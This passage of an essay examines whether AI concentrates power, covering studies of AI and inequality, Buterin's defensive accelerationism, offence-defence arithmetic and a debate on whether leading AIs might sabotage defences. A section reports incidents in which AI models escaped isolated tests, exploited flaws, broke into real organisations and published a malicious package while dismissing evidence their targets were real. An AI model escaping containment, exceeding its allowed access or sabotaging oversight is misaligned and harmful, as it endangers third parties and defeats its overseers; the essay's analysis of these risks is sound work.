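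The Kenyan experiment is probably a better guide to the power concentration objection than the earlier experiments, because gaining power, or resisting someone who is gaining it, is an open-ended task like running a business. A residents' group that wants to stop a factory must decide whether to sue, protest, negotiate or find a sympathetic politician, and an AI model can make a reasonable-sounding case for each.

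### More founders, but not many more winners

Studies from 2025 and 2026 also find that AI lets more people take part without making them equally successful. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) used records of more than 12.8 million new firms in China and found that many more firms started after ChatGPT's release. Small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the whole increase, but it was concentrated in regions where more people already had skills relevant to AI.

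*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that most of the extra founders work alone and that the number of high-quality, growing ventures has not risen in proportion. The Kenyan researchers point to evidence that the most experienced software developers gain the most from AI coding tools, the opposite of the pattern in the early experiments.

### When AI can only advise, and when it can work alone

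*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) explains mathematically why the people who gain most from AI are sometimes the least knowledgeable and sometimes the most knowledgeable. In the model, all firms can use the same AI. Each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, and earns money by solving problems of varying difficulty. Someone with knowledge of 0.6 who works alone can solve 60% of the problems.

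People who get stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, but this takes up the helper's time. Less knowledgeable people therefore become workers, who deal with routine problems, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help with the rest. A law firm works roughly this way when junior staff draft contracts and take only the difficult clauses to a partner.

Firms can also rent computers to run AI, which has a fixed level of knowledge. Ide and Talamàs compare AI that can only advise human workers, as in augmentation, with autonomous AI that can also do the work itself. In one of their examples, the AI has knowledge of 0.85 and each request for help takes half a unit of the helper's time. Solving the model with those numbers gives these incomes:

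| | Before AI | AI can only advise | AI can also work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Owner of one unit of computing power | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

In Ide and Talamàs's example, the least knowledgeable person can solve 85% of problems when AI can only advise. The advice is free because they assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. Some computers are therefore idle, and competition drives their rent to zero. The most knowledgeable person loses income because workers need human experts less.

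When AI can work alone, a unit of computing power that isn't advising anyone can earn 0.85 by solving problems itself, so nobody will rent it out for less. One unit can advise two of the least knowledgeable workers, who together produce 1.7. After paying 0.85 in rent, they keep about 0.43 each, which is more than they earned before AI but half of what they earned when AI could only advise.

The most knowledgeable person now earns the most by supervising AI workers. Each AI worker needs help with 15% of its problems, so one expert can supervise about 13 of them. Their output is 13.3 and their rent is 11.3, which leaves the expert with 2.

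Less capable autonomous AI is worse for the least knowledgeable people. If its knowledge is only 0.425, it competes with them for routine work, and the best problem solvers switch to supervising AI instead of helping human workers. The least knowledgeable people then end up poorer than before AI, while the most knowledgeable still gain. But if AI could solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people would lose.

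Ide and Talamàs think their model can reconcile the conflicting evidence about AI and work. The early experiments tested assistants that could only advise, and such assistants should help weaker workers most. Other studies find that AI replaces less skilled workers and raises the productivity of more skilled ones, as basic autonomous AI does in the model.

This suggests that AI can reduce inequality if people keep doing the work, which supports the case for augmentation. But in the model, total output is always higher when AI can work alone, so a country that forbids that gives up some wealth.

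The model also leaves out the problem that the Kenyan owners faced. In the model, AI either solves a problem or fails to, and it never persuades anyone to make a harmful price cut. Computing power is also currently scarce, so the people who own it can charge for it even when AI only gives advice.

### Who is getting the practice?

People in rich countries use AI more, which gives them an advantage if using it well takes practice. Microsoft estimated that the gap in use between the Global North and the Global South was 10.6 percentage points in the second half of 2025. 凤凰网 reported that it had grown to 12.6 points by the second quarter of 2026.

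But the North's share was about 1.8 times the South's in both periods. So the South is falling behind only if differences matter more than ratios, which is the same distinction that separates the two kinds of contest function.

The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) lists unequal access to the internet, electricity and basic digital skills as causes of the rich-poor divide in AI use. Fixing these problems would not be enough to equalise the benefits. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that countries also differ sharply in their ability to turn access into productivity, partly because some have weak management and institutions. It recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, task-specific AI tools to local languages and needs.

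Anthropic's *Economic Index* found in September 2025 that Claude use per working-age person was strongly correlated with a country's income. Use also differs by occupation. Coding made up 36% of the conversations in Anthropic's sample, and in January 2026 Anthropic reported that the tasks people use Claude for tend to require more education than tasks in the wider economy. These figures cover only one company's product, which is especially popular with programmers.

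Experience with chatbots may matter less than knowledge of the subject. In Kenya, Otis and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between business owners who already used ChatGPT every week and those who did not. If that is generally true, a struggling shopkeeper will gain more from business training than from learning to write prompts.

### What more money buys

People with the same model can spend very different amounts on using it. Suppose a quarry company wants to expand and a group of residents wants to stop it. Both use the same model to prepare for the planning hearing, but the company can spend a thousand times as much on it.

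The company can use more computing power on each question. If one attempt has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw in the residents' noise survey, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance. Another ten would raise that only to 99%. Attempts by the same model also tend to repeat the same mistakes, and someone has to check which of the flaws are real.

Running many agents in parallel may be a more lasting advantage. The company could have 300 agents each study a different past hearing overnight, while the residents study the few that seem most relevant. This advantage grows until the company runs out of useful work for its agents.

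The company can also give its AI tools better data, and far more of it, including drilling records, traffic counts and correspondence with officials. The Kenyan assistant had no information about a business except what its owner typed into WhatsApp, and the researchers suggest that access to business records could help such tools avoid generic advice.

Finally, the company has lawyers, engineers and press officers to act on what the AI finds. The residents may get an equally good list of twenty things to do, but only have time after work for three of them.

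Usage-based billing for AI can make spending power more important, because customers can buy as much as they can afford, whereas a flat subscription gives every subscriber a similar allowance. Microsoft is moving towards usage-based billing. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of customers using usage-based credits for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects businesses to pay more as AI agents take on more valuable work.

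Cheap AI still helps people who previously could not afford an expert. The Kenyan assistant cost a few dollars per person to provide, while most business training programmes cost hundreds. The residents' first $20 may buy them a decent explanation of planning law, which the company's lawyers already knew. Spending power therefore matters more when there is a lot of useful work to do than when both sides need the answer to one question.

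Augmentation also limits what money can buy, because a person has to make each decision. A company that wants to make ten times as many decisions must hire more people or give them less time for each one. With autonomous AI, it can rent more computers instead.

### Better off, but less powerful

Even a tool that makes everyone richer and reduces inequality between workers can shift power towards owners. Suppose a company employs two customer support agents. The better one handles 20 requests a day and the other 10, and each request is worth $10 to the company. It pays them $150 and $75 a day and keeps the remaining $75.

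The company then gives both of them the same AI assistant, and they handle 24 and 22 requests a day. The company now takes in $460, pays them $160 and $120, and keeps $180.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Better agent | $150 | $160 |
| Weaker agent | $75 | $120 |
| Company | $75 | $180 |
| Company's share of the total | 25% | 39% |

Everyone has gained, and the weaker agent's pay has risen from half of the better agent's to three-quarters. An experiment that measured only the agents' work would correctly show that AI had reduced inequality between them, but it would miss that the company's income has grown much faster than theirs.

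That change could affect who would win if the agents and the company later fought over working conditions. Suppose each side put a day's income into the dispute, the agents pooled theirs, and the ratio form applied with a decisiveness of 2. The company's chance of winning would rise from 10% to 29%, even though the agents would have more money than before.

The better agents' bargaining position may also be weaker than their wages suggest. Before the company introduced AI, a beginner replacing one of them would have handled half as many requests. Now the difference is small, so threatening to leave gives them less leverage. Anthropic describes a similar possibility for travel agents, who could be left with routine ticket purchases if AI took over the complicated planning. In some other occupations, AI could instead take over the least skilled tasks, which might make the remaining workers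 harder to replace.

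## Can defensive technology protect the many from the strongest actor?

Having better AI, or using it better, would matter less if defence were much easier than attack. A good lock protects a frail householder from a strong burglar. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that favour defence and do not need central control. He introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and answered critics in *d/acc* (January 2025).

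The name plays on "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants faster technological progress of almost every kind. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm, but he doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will produce the technologies that make people safer.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts defences into four areas:

- Physical defence helps people get by when infrastructure fails. One example is the satellite internet service Starlink, which kept Ukraine connected during the war with Russia.
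- Biological defence makes it harder for diseases to spread. Lamps that emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, can disable viruses in the air of a room.
- Cyber defence protects computers and data. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, lets someone prove that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are.
- Information defence helps people judge what is true. On the social network X, Community Notes attaches users' corrections to misleading posts, favouring corrections that people across the political spectrum approve.

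People can agree more easily on who the attacker is in cyber defence than in information defence. Nearly everyone would call a hacker who emptied a bank account an attacker, but fewer people would say the same of someone who posted a disputed claim about a vaccine.

It is often hard to say whether a technology is defensive. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. A technology may also protect people without being decentralised. SpaceX owns Starlink, so Ukrainians who rely on it depend on one company's decisions.

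### Mountains, steppes and castles

Buterin argues that people who can defend themselves easily tend to be freer as well as safer. His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power and voters settle major questions by referendum. He credits its survival partly to clever politics and partly to its mountains. Mountains also helped the stateless peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Asia, stay independent. He contrasts Switzerland and Zomia with the open steppes of Eurasia, which he calls the exact opposite of a governance utopia.

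Buterin expects that when defence is hard, people will fight until the strongest of them rules. Or someone may offer to protect everyone else and then stay in charge permanently.

A few examples cannot establish a general rule, and there are exceptions, such as North Korea, which is also mostly mountainous. Buterin also says he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like that of medieval feudalism, with its lords and castles. Castles defended well, but they protected lords from their own peasants as well as from other lords. Defences therefore help the many only if the many can have them, much as Orwell thought weapons helped ordinary people only if they were cheap and simple.

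### Why Buterin does not want a central protector

A government could build many of these defences itself, perhaps faster. Buterin objects that the central authority is often a source of danger. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

He also thinks good defences reduce the need for coercion. If the internet is secure, police have less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to punish people for spreading a disease.

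Defences that work against any attacker spare communities some of the decisions about whom to punish. Communities find it hard to make these decisions together, as Buterin learned from Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which users' donations determine how a fund is divided among projects. After some users objected to Twitter influencers receiving money, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, but many participants hated the idea.

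Buterin later described this approach as armouring the sheep instead of hunting the wolves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that armour is sometimes impractical. Societies catch murderers, for example, because it isn't feasible for everyone to wear body armour. Buterin had already accepted that example in 2023, so they disagree mainly about how many threats armour can stop. Someone needs the power to pursue the attackers behind the remaining threats, and could abuse that power.

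Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He thinks no defence could stop them, so the only sensible protection is for nobody to discover them. Nobody knows whether such technologies exist, but if they do, giving everyone powerful research tools would make it more likely that someone finds one.

### If the second-strongest AI builds defences

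*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast. In one ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world's economy and in 2030 kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objected that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful in this story while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

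He roughly estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for an 18-fold reduction overall. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so after this reduction each case would lead to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak would die out.

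These numbers are guesses, and the result depends on nearly everyone having the protection. If half of the spread occurred among unprotected people, each measles case would still lead to about eight others. Buterin thinks even an imperfect defence could deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose, if it made an attack likely to fail at least partly.

His argument requires three things:

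- Local authorities run physical security, and the strongest AI does not control all of them.
- The strongest AI cannot immediately hack everyone's defences.
- It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interests, so that a person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI would have a slightly weaker AI to analyse its claims. Message Checker, a Taiwanese app, already does a simple version of this by scanning messages on the user's phone for suspicious links and rumours. Universal adoption would be slow, but Buterin thinks equipping politicians, civil servants and some company staff might be enough at first.

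The same reasoning applies if a company or government controls the strongest AI. But Buterin concedes that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. D/acc therefore needs the gap between models to stay small, because it doesn't make a large gap harmless.

In 2023 he had doubted that it would. He called a balance of power among many companies with many AIs inherently unstable, because the strongest AI might improve itself and pull ahead. Nielsen was also very sceptical, because information businesses often end with one winner taking most of the market.

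### Is a six-month lead too much?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a rival with trustworthy AI could block any particular attack if it prepared carefully. But he doubts that such a rival would exist, because he expects the leading companies to buy their competitors, merge with them or drive them out of business. Even if a rival survived, he thinks it probably couldn't defend itself against an AI six months ahead of its own, which could think of an attack that the weaker AI had missed, or sabotage the rival's defences.

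Resisting one kind of attack may not be enough. In Kokotajlo's example, even if France's power grid and computer networks were safe from hacking, the country would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the combined industries of the United States and China.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, answered in Kokotajlo's discussion that a six-month delay seems fine, because building so much physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years. This argument works better against robot armies than against fast attacks that need no factories. If an attacker needs three years to build its army and a defender needs three years to prepare, a defender who starts six months late will be five-sixths ready when the attack comes. But if the attacker needs only a month to hack its rivals or win over their leaders, the attack will be over before that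 defender starts preparing.

Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was speeding up its own development. The leading companies' public models are within about three months of one another, but the best open-weight models usually trail by more. By Kokotajlo's standard, one of the large companies might be strong enough to protect people, but people probably could not protect themselves with open-weight models.

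Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that the best AIs in *AI 2027* are allied and would also build the defences. If a defence threatened their plans, they could withhold it or build a poor version. More companies might not help, because they would all train their AIs by similar methods on similar data.

Davidson suggested that a company's staff could check its AI for sabotage by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and asking human experts for their own 50. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that people seldom agree on what such evidence means. He compared the staff to today's public, who might want OpenAI to adopt rules against concentrated power but have no agreed list of reforms. Without one, they cannot tell whether OpenAI is neglecting important ones.

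Demski's objection weakens if each AI faithfully serves its owner, since rival companies and governments have real conflicts of interest. But these rivals can still make deals, and the owner of the strongest AI could deliberately leave a flaw in the security software it sells. Lukas Finnveden suggested having several companies supply the AI for different military units. He was thinking of AIs that might turn against humans, but this arrangement would also make it harder for the head of one company to seize control of an army.

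### Who pays for defences that benefit everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, if defensive AI keeps up with harmful AI. He also noted that governments did not invest massively in preventive defences even after Covid. His examples suggest that people often fail to build defences they could build, but do not show that defence is technically hard.

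Nielsen's explanation is that safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose filters and lamps for the shared spaces of a block of 100 flats cost $10,000 and are worth $200 to each household. The total benefit is $20,000, but no household would spend $10,000 to gain $200. If the residents try to split the cost at $100 each, any household can refuse and hope that the others pay. Nielsen thinks that even the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He says that d/acc lacks an explanation of how to change the market so that safety is profitable.

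Buterin's January 2025 essay takes up this problem, and he admits that d/acc can make it worse. A company that gives away its designs and avoids becoming a gatekeeper also gives up some of the usual ways to make money. One of his remedies is quadratic funding, in which a shared fund tops up small donations. To find a project's total, the fund adds the square roots of all the donations and squares the result:

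funding = (√c1 + √c2 + … + √cn)²

Here, c1 to cn are the individual donations. If all 100 households give $1, the formula yields $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the fund. If one rich household gives $100 and nobody else gives, it yields only $100. The formula rewards broad support, but someone still has to put money into the fund. Critics also complain that the method rewards popularity and gives nothing to useful software that works in the background.

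In deep funding, Buterin's newer idea, jurors answer simple questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a result. Competing AI models then extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of projects. This might help funders spend money more wisely, but it does not raise money.

Buterin suggests that if an AI hacks equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owner should be legally liable. This would give a hospital or laboratory a reason to secure its computers in advance. But he concedes that liability does not restrain militaries and others above the law, and he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

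### What people had built by late 2026

Much of the early money for biological defence came from a large accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021, which paid for two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. Balvi has funded air filtering in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, research on far-UVC, cheap tests, vaccines, and software for spotting early signs of epidemics in public data. It requires the projects it funds to be open source.

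By January 2025 Buterin could also point to progress on open-source vaccines and to governments using zero-knowledge proofs in identity systems. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, had a defensive technology programme called def/acc. But Buterin acknowledged that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were proprietary.

In biology, the deployment of defenses remains far behind their development. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) wrote in *Biosecurity Strategy* that there are ways to reduce the risk of engineered pandemics, but no teams in place to deploy them. They add that AI tools for designing a pathogen may improve as fast as computers do, while people have to install air filters building by building.

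Personal AI is also still far from the independence that Buterin wants. In October 2026 he described an experimental "paranoid mode" for his own AI agent. Faridi (2026), in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents*, reports that it combines anonymous payments, a network that hides the user's location, and software on the user's device that rewrites requests before sending them. This makes it harder for an AI company to identify the user. But the agent still relies on outside models, whose owners can change or withdraw them.

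One of the largest defensive efforts, the search for software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, has been centralised. It may protect a great many people, but Anthropic alone decided who could take part.

The biggest problem may be that defensive technology takes too long to develop. To illustrate d/acc, Buterin imagined a city in 2042 where people carry pocket air testers and stop a pandemic within two months. The criticism he found most compelling was that superintelligent AI might arrive long before then. If liability proved too weak, he would support creating the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. This would allow more time to build decentralised defences, but only by giving a few institutions control over nearly all advanced AI.

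### Dominance without an attack

All four kinds of defence mainly protect against attacks, deception and disasters. A company that grew rich enough to buy most of a country's farmland would not need to hack anyone or release a virus, so secure software and air filters would not stop it. Community Notes would have nothing to correct if the company was open about what it was doing. Nielsen wrote that he did not understand well how d/acc relates to inequalities of wealth.

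D/acc does help indirectly by letting people protect themselves. Those who can't often turn to a large company, which then gains power over them. Buterin gives the example of email, where spam is so hard to fight that a few big providers dominate and running an independent service is very difficult. Better anti-spam tools that anyone could use might have kept the market more open. Cryptocurrencies and open-source software can similarly give people an alternative if a bank or technology company shuts them out.

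However, an alternative is useful only to people who can use it. Nielsen notes that his web browser is open source, so in principle he could change it, but in practice he is stuck with what its makers give him. He thinks technology gives control to the people who make the tools, even when they publish the code. A superintelligent AI might rewrite the browser for him, but he expects that to restore only some of the lost control, because saying exactly what one wants is a difficult skill.

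Buterin has seen that preventing dominance takes work even where nearly everyone claims to oppose it. A program called Prysm once ran more than 70% of the Ethereum network. Its share had fallen below 45% by the time he wrote in 2023, but only because people in the community pushed for alternatives. He concluded that markets do not prevent dominance automatically. Ethereum's users had a common interest in reducing Prysm's share, but the customers of a dominant AI company may each prefer its better product.

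This weakness also undermines the defences against attack. The second-strongest AI can protect people from the strongest only while the two have independent owners. If the leading company buys its closest rival, or wins all the rival's customers with a better model, people lose that protection without any attack.

By December 2026 Buterin was putting more emphasis on preventing such a lead. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes his criticism of "Plan C", in which a laboratory that cares about safety would gain a lead, press for a worldwide halt and later share the benefits. He argued that if several laboratories tried this, each might see the others as a threat and race harder. He suggested physically dividing a model's parameters between countries, so that no single organisation could easily control the whole model.

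Buterin was also sympathetic to open-weight developers, because their models could reduce the closed laboratories' advantage and give more people defensive tools. He doubted promises to share the wealth from AI. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he warned that such programmes might mostly benefit citizens of the company's own country and leave most people elsewhere with no legal claim to the money.

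## Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Defensive technology protects people only if defenders can keep up with attackers who also have AI. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. It differs between fields and can shift as both sides spend more, so giving everyone the same tools does not necessarily make everyone equally safe.

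### Why one gap can be enough

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 independent weak points, such as passwords, devices and programs, and each has a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack. An attacker who tries them all needs only one to fail. The chance that all 1,000 hold is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If each weak point holds 99.99% of the time, that chance rises to about 90%.

AI can make it easy for an attacker to test every weak point. If an attacker had time to test only 50 of the original 1,000 weak points, the hospital would keep the attacker out about 95% of the time. If AI lets the attacker test all 1,000, the hospital can get back to 95% only by making each one twenty times less likely to fail. Both sides may have the same model, but the attacker only has to run it, while the hospital has to replace old machines and retrain staff.

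The same arithmetic can help the defender, because an attacker who gets in may need many more steps to reach anything valuable. AISI's simulated attack on a company network had 32 steps. If each step of such an attack had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, the attacker would finish unnoticed only about 19% of the time.

In practice, weak points are often linked. If all 1,000 weak points depended on the same program and failed only when it did, there would be a 99.9% chance that they all held, but a single flaw in the program would open them all. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study institutions whose AI agents share an underlying model. In their analysis, attackers' advantage in system-wide attacks grows as both sides' AI improves, though their numbers are only illustrative. A billion people relying on a few companies' models would give attackers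 a similar target.

### Why more spending may help attackers first and defenders later

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the offence-defence balance can change as both sides spend more. People often describe the balance as a fixed ratio, such as $3 million of attack to overcome $1 million of defence, but in the paper's two main examples, extra spending first favours attack and later favours defence.

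One example is a hypothetical invasion across a border with ten crossings, each with room for at most 1,000 soldiers from each side. Attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they overcome. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly.

- With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the defender has 100 at each crossing. The attacker sends everyone to one crossing, and 800 get through.
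- With 3,000 on each side, the attacker fills three crossings with 300 defenders at each, and 1,200 get through.
- With 5,000 on each side, there are 500 defenders at each crossing. The attacker can't fit enough soldiers into any crossing to break through.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think something similar may have happened in 1940, when Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line. France had not extended these fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

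Their other example is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. If both search at random, the attacker can expect to hold this many that still work:

A × (1 − D/N)

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has about nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if both find all 100, it falls to zero.

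Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- The defence wins at any point it protects fully.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less spending, the defender leaves a gap that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack achieves something if it succeeds at any one point, and nothing if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping one incoming missile, on average two out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of missiles, because they would interfere with one another.

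Wide access to AI may not enable every organisation to protect all its weak points. A large bank might manage it, while a village clinic with the same AI model still lacks the staff to do so. Defence could therefore gain the advantage in large organisations long before it does in small ones.

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Garfinkel and Dafoe were unsure whether automated searches for software flaws would help attackers or defenders in the short run. More searching might favour attackers at first, but defenders would benefit if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws. They thought defenders would gain in the long run if the tools could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more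 than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Other defenders could not fix flaws as fast as AI found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the company had disclosed 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

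Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that a flaw stops being useful to attackers once the defender finds it, but attackers can use a flaw until it is fixed. If a defender had found all 100 flaws in the earlier example but fixed only 14, roughly the proportion in Anthropic's figures, an attacker with the same tool could still use the other 86.

The number of patches was low partly because maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and much of that time remained. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So wide access helped defenders who had people to act on what the AI found.

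In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says that Mythos finds more sophisticated ones and is better at exploiting them. If Schneier is right, keeping Mythos from the public gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic suggests.

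### When AI models broke into real systems

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from an isolated test. They escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

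Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The models' task was to attack fictional targets. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's system. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

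In another of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, before the registry's automated security removed it.

Anthropic first blamed the faulty set-up more than the models. In September, when it disclosed a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. In Anthropic's simulation of part of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Wider access to such models could therefore cause unintended break-ins.

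The incidents show that AI can defeat careless security without a skilled person directing each step. They are weaker evidence about well-protected systems, because Claude needed only basic techniques. OpenAI's case is more worrying in that respect, since its models found a new flaw. The models in both companies' tests ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, so the public versions would have been harder to use this way. But someone with an open-weight model may be able to remove its safeguards.

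Hugging Face's response to the attack gives some support to the case for wide access, because it shows that restrictions meant to stop attackers can also leave victims without help. Its security team first tried to analyse the attack with an American company's frontier model, but the model's safeguards hindered the work. Hugging Face said such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reports that the team used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

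### Is attack cheap for anyone, or only for the strongest?

An advantage for attackers can undermine the case for wide access in two ways. If almost anyone can attack easily, giving everyone AI creates disorder, and frightened people may demand central control. Restricting access may help in this case. If only the strongest actor can attack easily, wide access causes less disorder but does little to restrain that actor, and restricting access could protect its advantage.

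*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, includes a fictional scenario in which wide access to AI leads to disorder and then, without anyone planning it, to more concentrated power. A research group breaks through the safeguards of a powerful open-weight model, and unrestricted versions spread online. Hackers use them to attack small businesses and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of large models, and small businesses have to buy protection from companies with closed models.

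Evidence from 2026 suggests that almost anyone with a capable model could soon attack neglected software cheaply. Anthropic warned that many companies would soon produce models as capable as its Mythos Preview. The threat to well-maintained software is more likely to come from the few organisations that have the best model, at least in the months before others match it. Early access that helps a trusted company protect people could also help an untrustworthy one attack them.

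### Biology and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

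Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. Even if nearly everyone wanted peace, a few people would have destroyed cities.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

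- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If one person in a million belonged to that last group, it would have about 8,000 members worldwide. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight, which would be far too many if each could start a pandemic.

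Bostrom's general remedy is therefore extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. He thinks states might have to build such a system before the danger appears, because they could have only hours or days to react once it does.

This would require the concentration of power that wide access is supposed to prevent. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellions, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to approve the system's use, but he isn't sure this would work in practice. He does not claim that the benefits of central control outweigh its dangers.

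He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to an early version in 2018, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

In biology, the greater worry is that attacks could become easy for anyone. Defenders have to protect many buildings and people, and a disease that gets through one gap can spread to others. But an attacker needs materials and laboratory skills as well as advice. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. That would put one step under central control without requiring everyone to wear a surveillance device.

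This case is mostly theoretical, unlike the evidence from software. It supports some limits on access to dangerous biological tools more strongly than restrictions on AI in general.

### Persuasion and surveillance

A fraudster may need to deceive only one employee to get a payment approved, and AI lets almost anyone write convincing messages to thousands of employees for little money. Defenders cannot fix people's weaknesses as they fix a flaw in software, because employees warned about one false story may still believe the next. AI can also help defenders. Mythos Preview helped a bank with early access to the model stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

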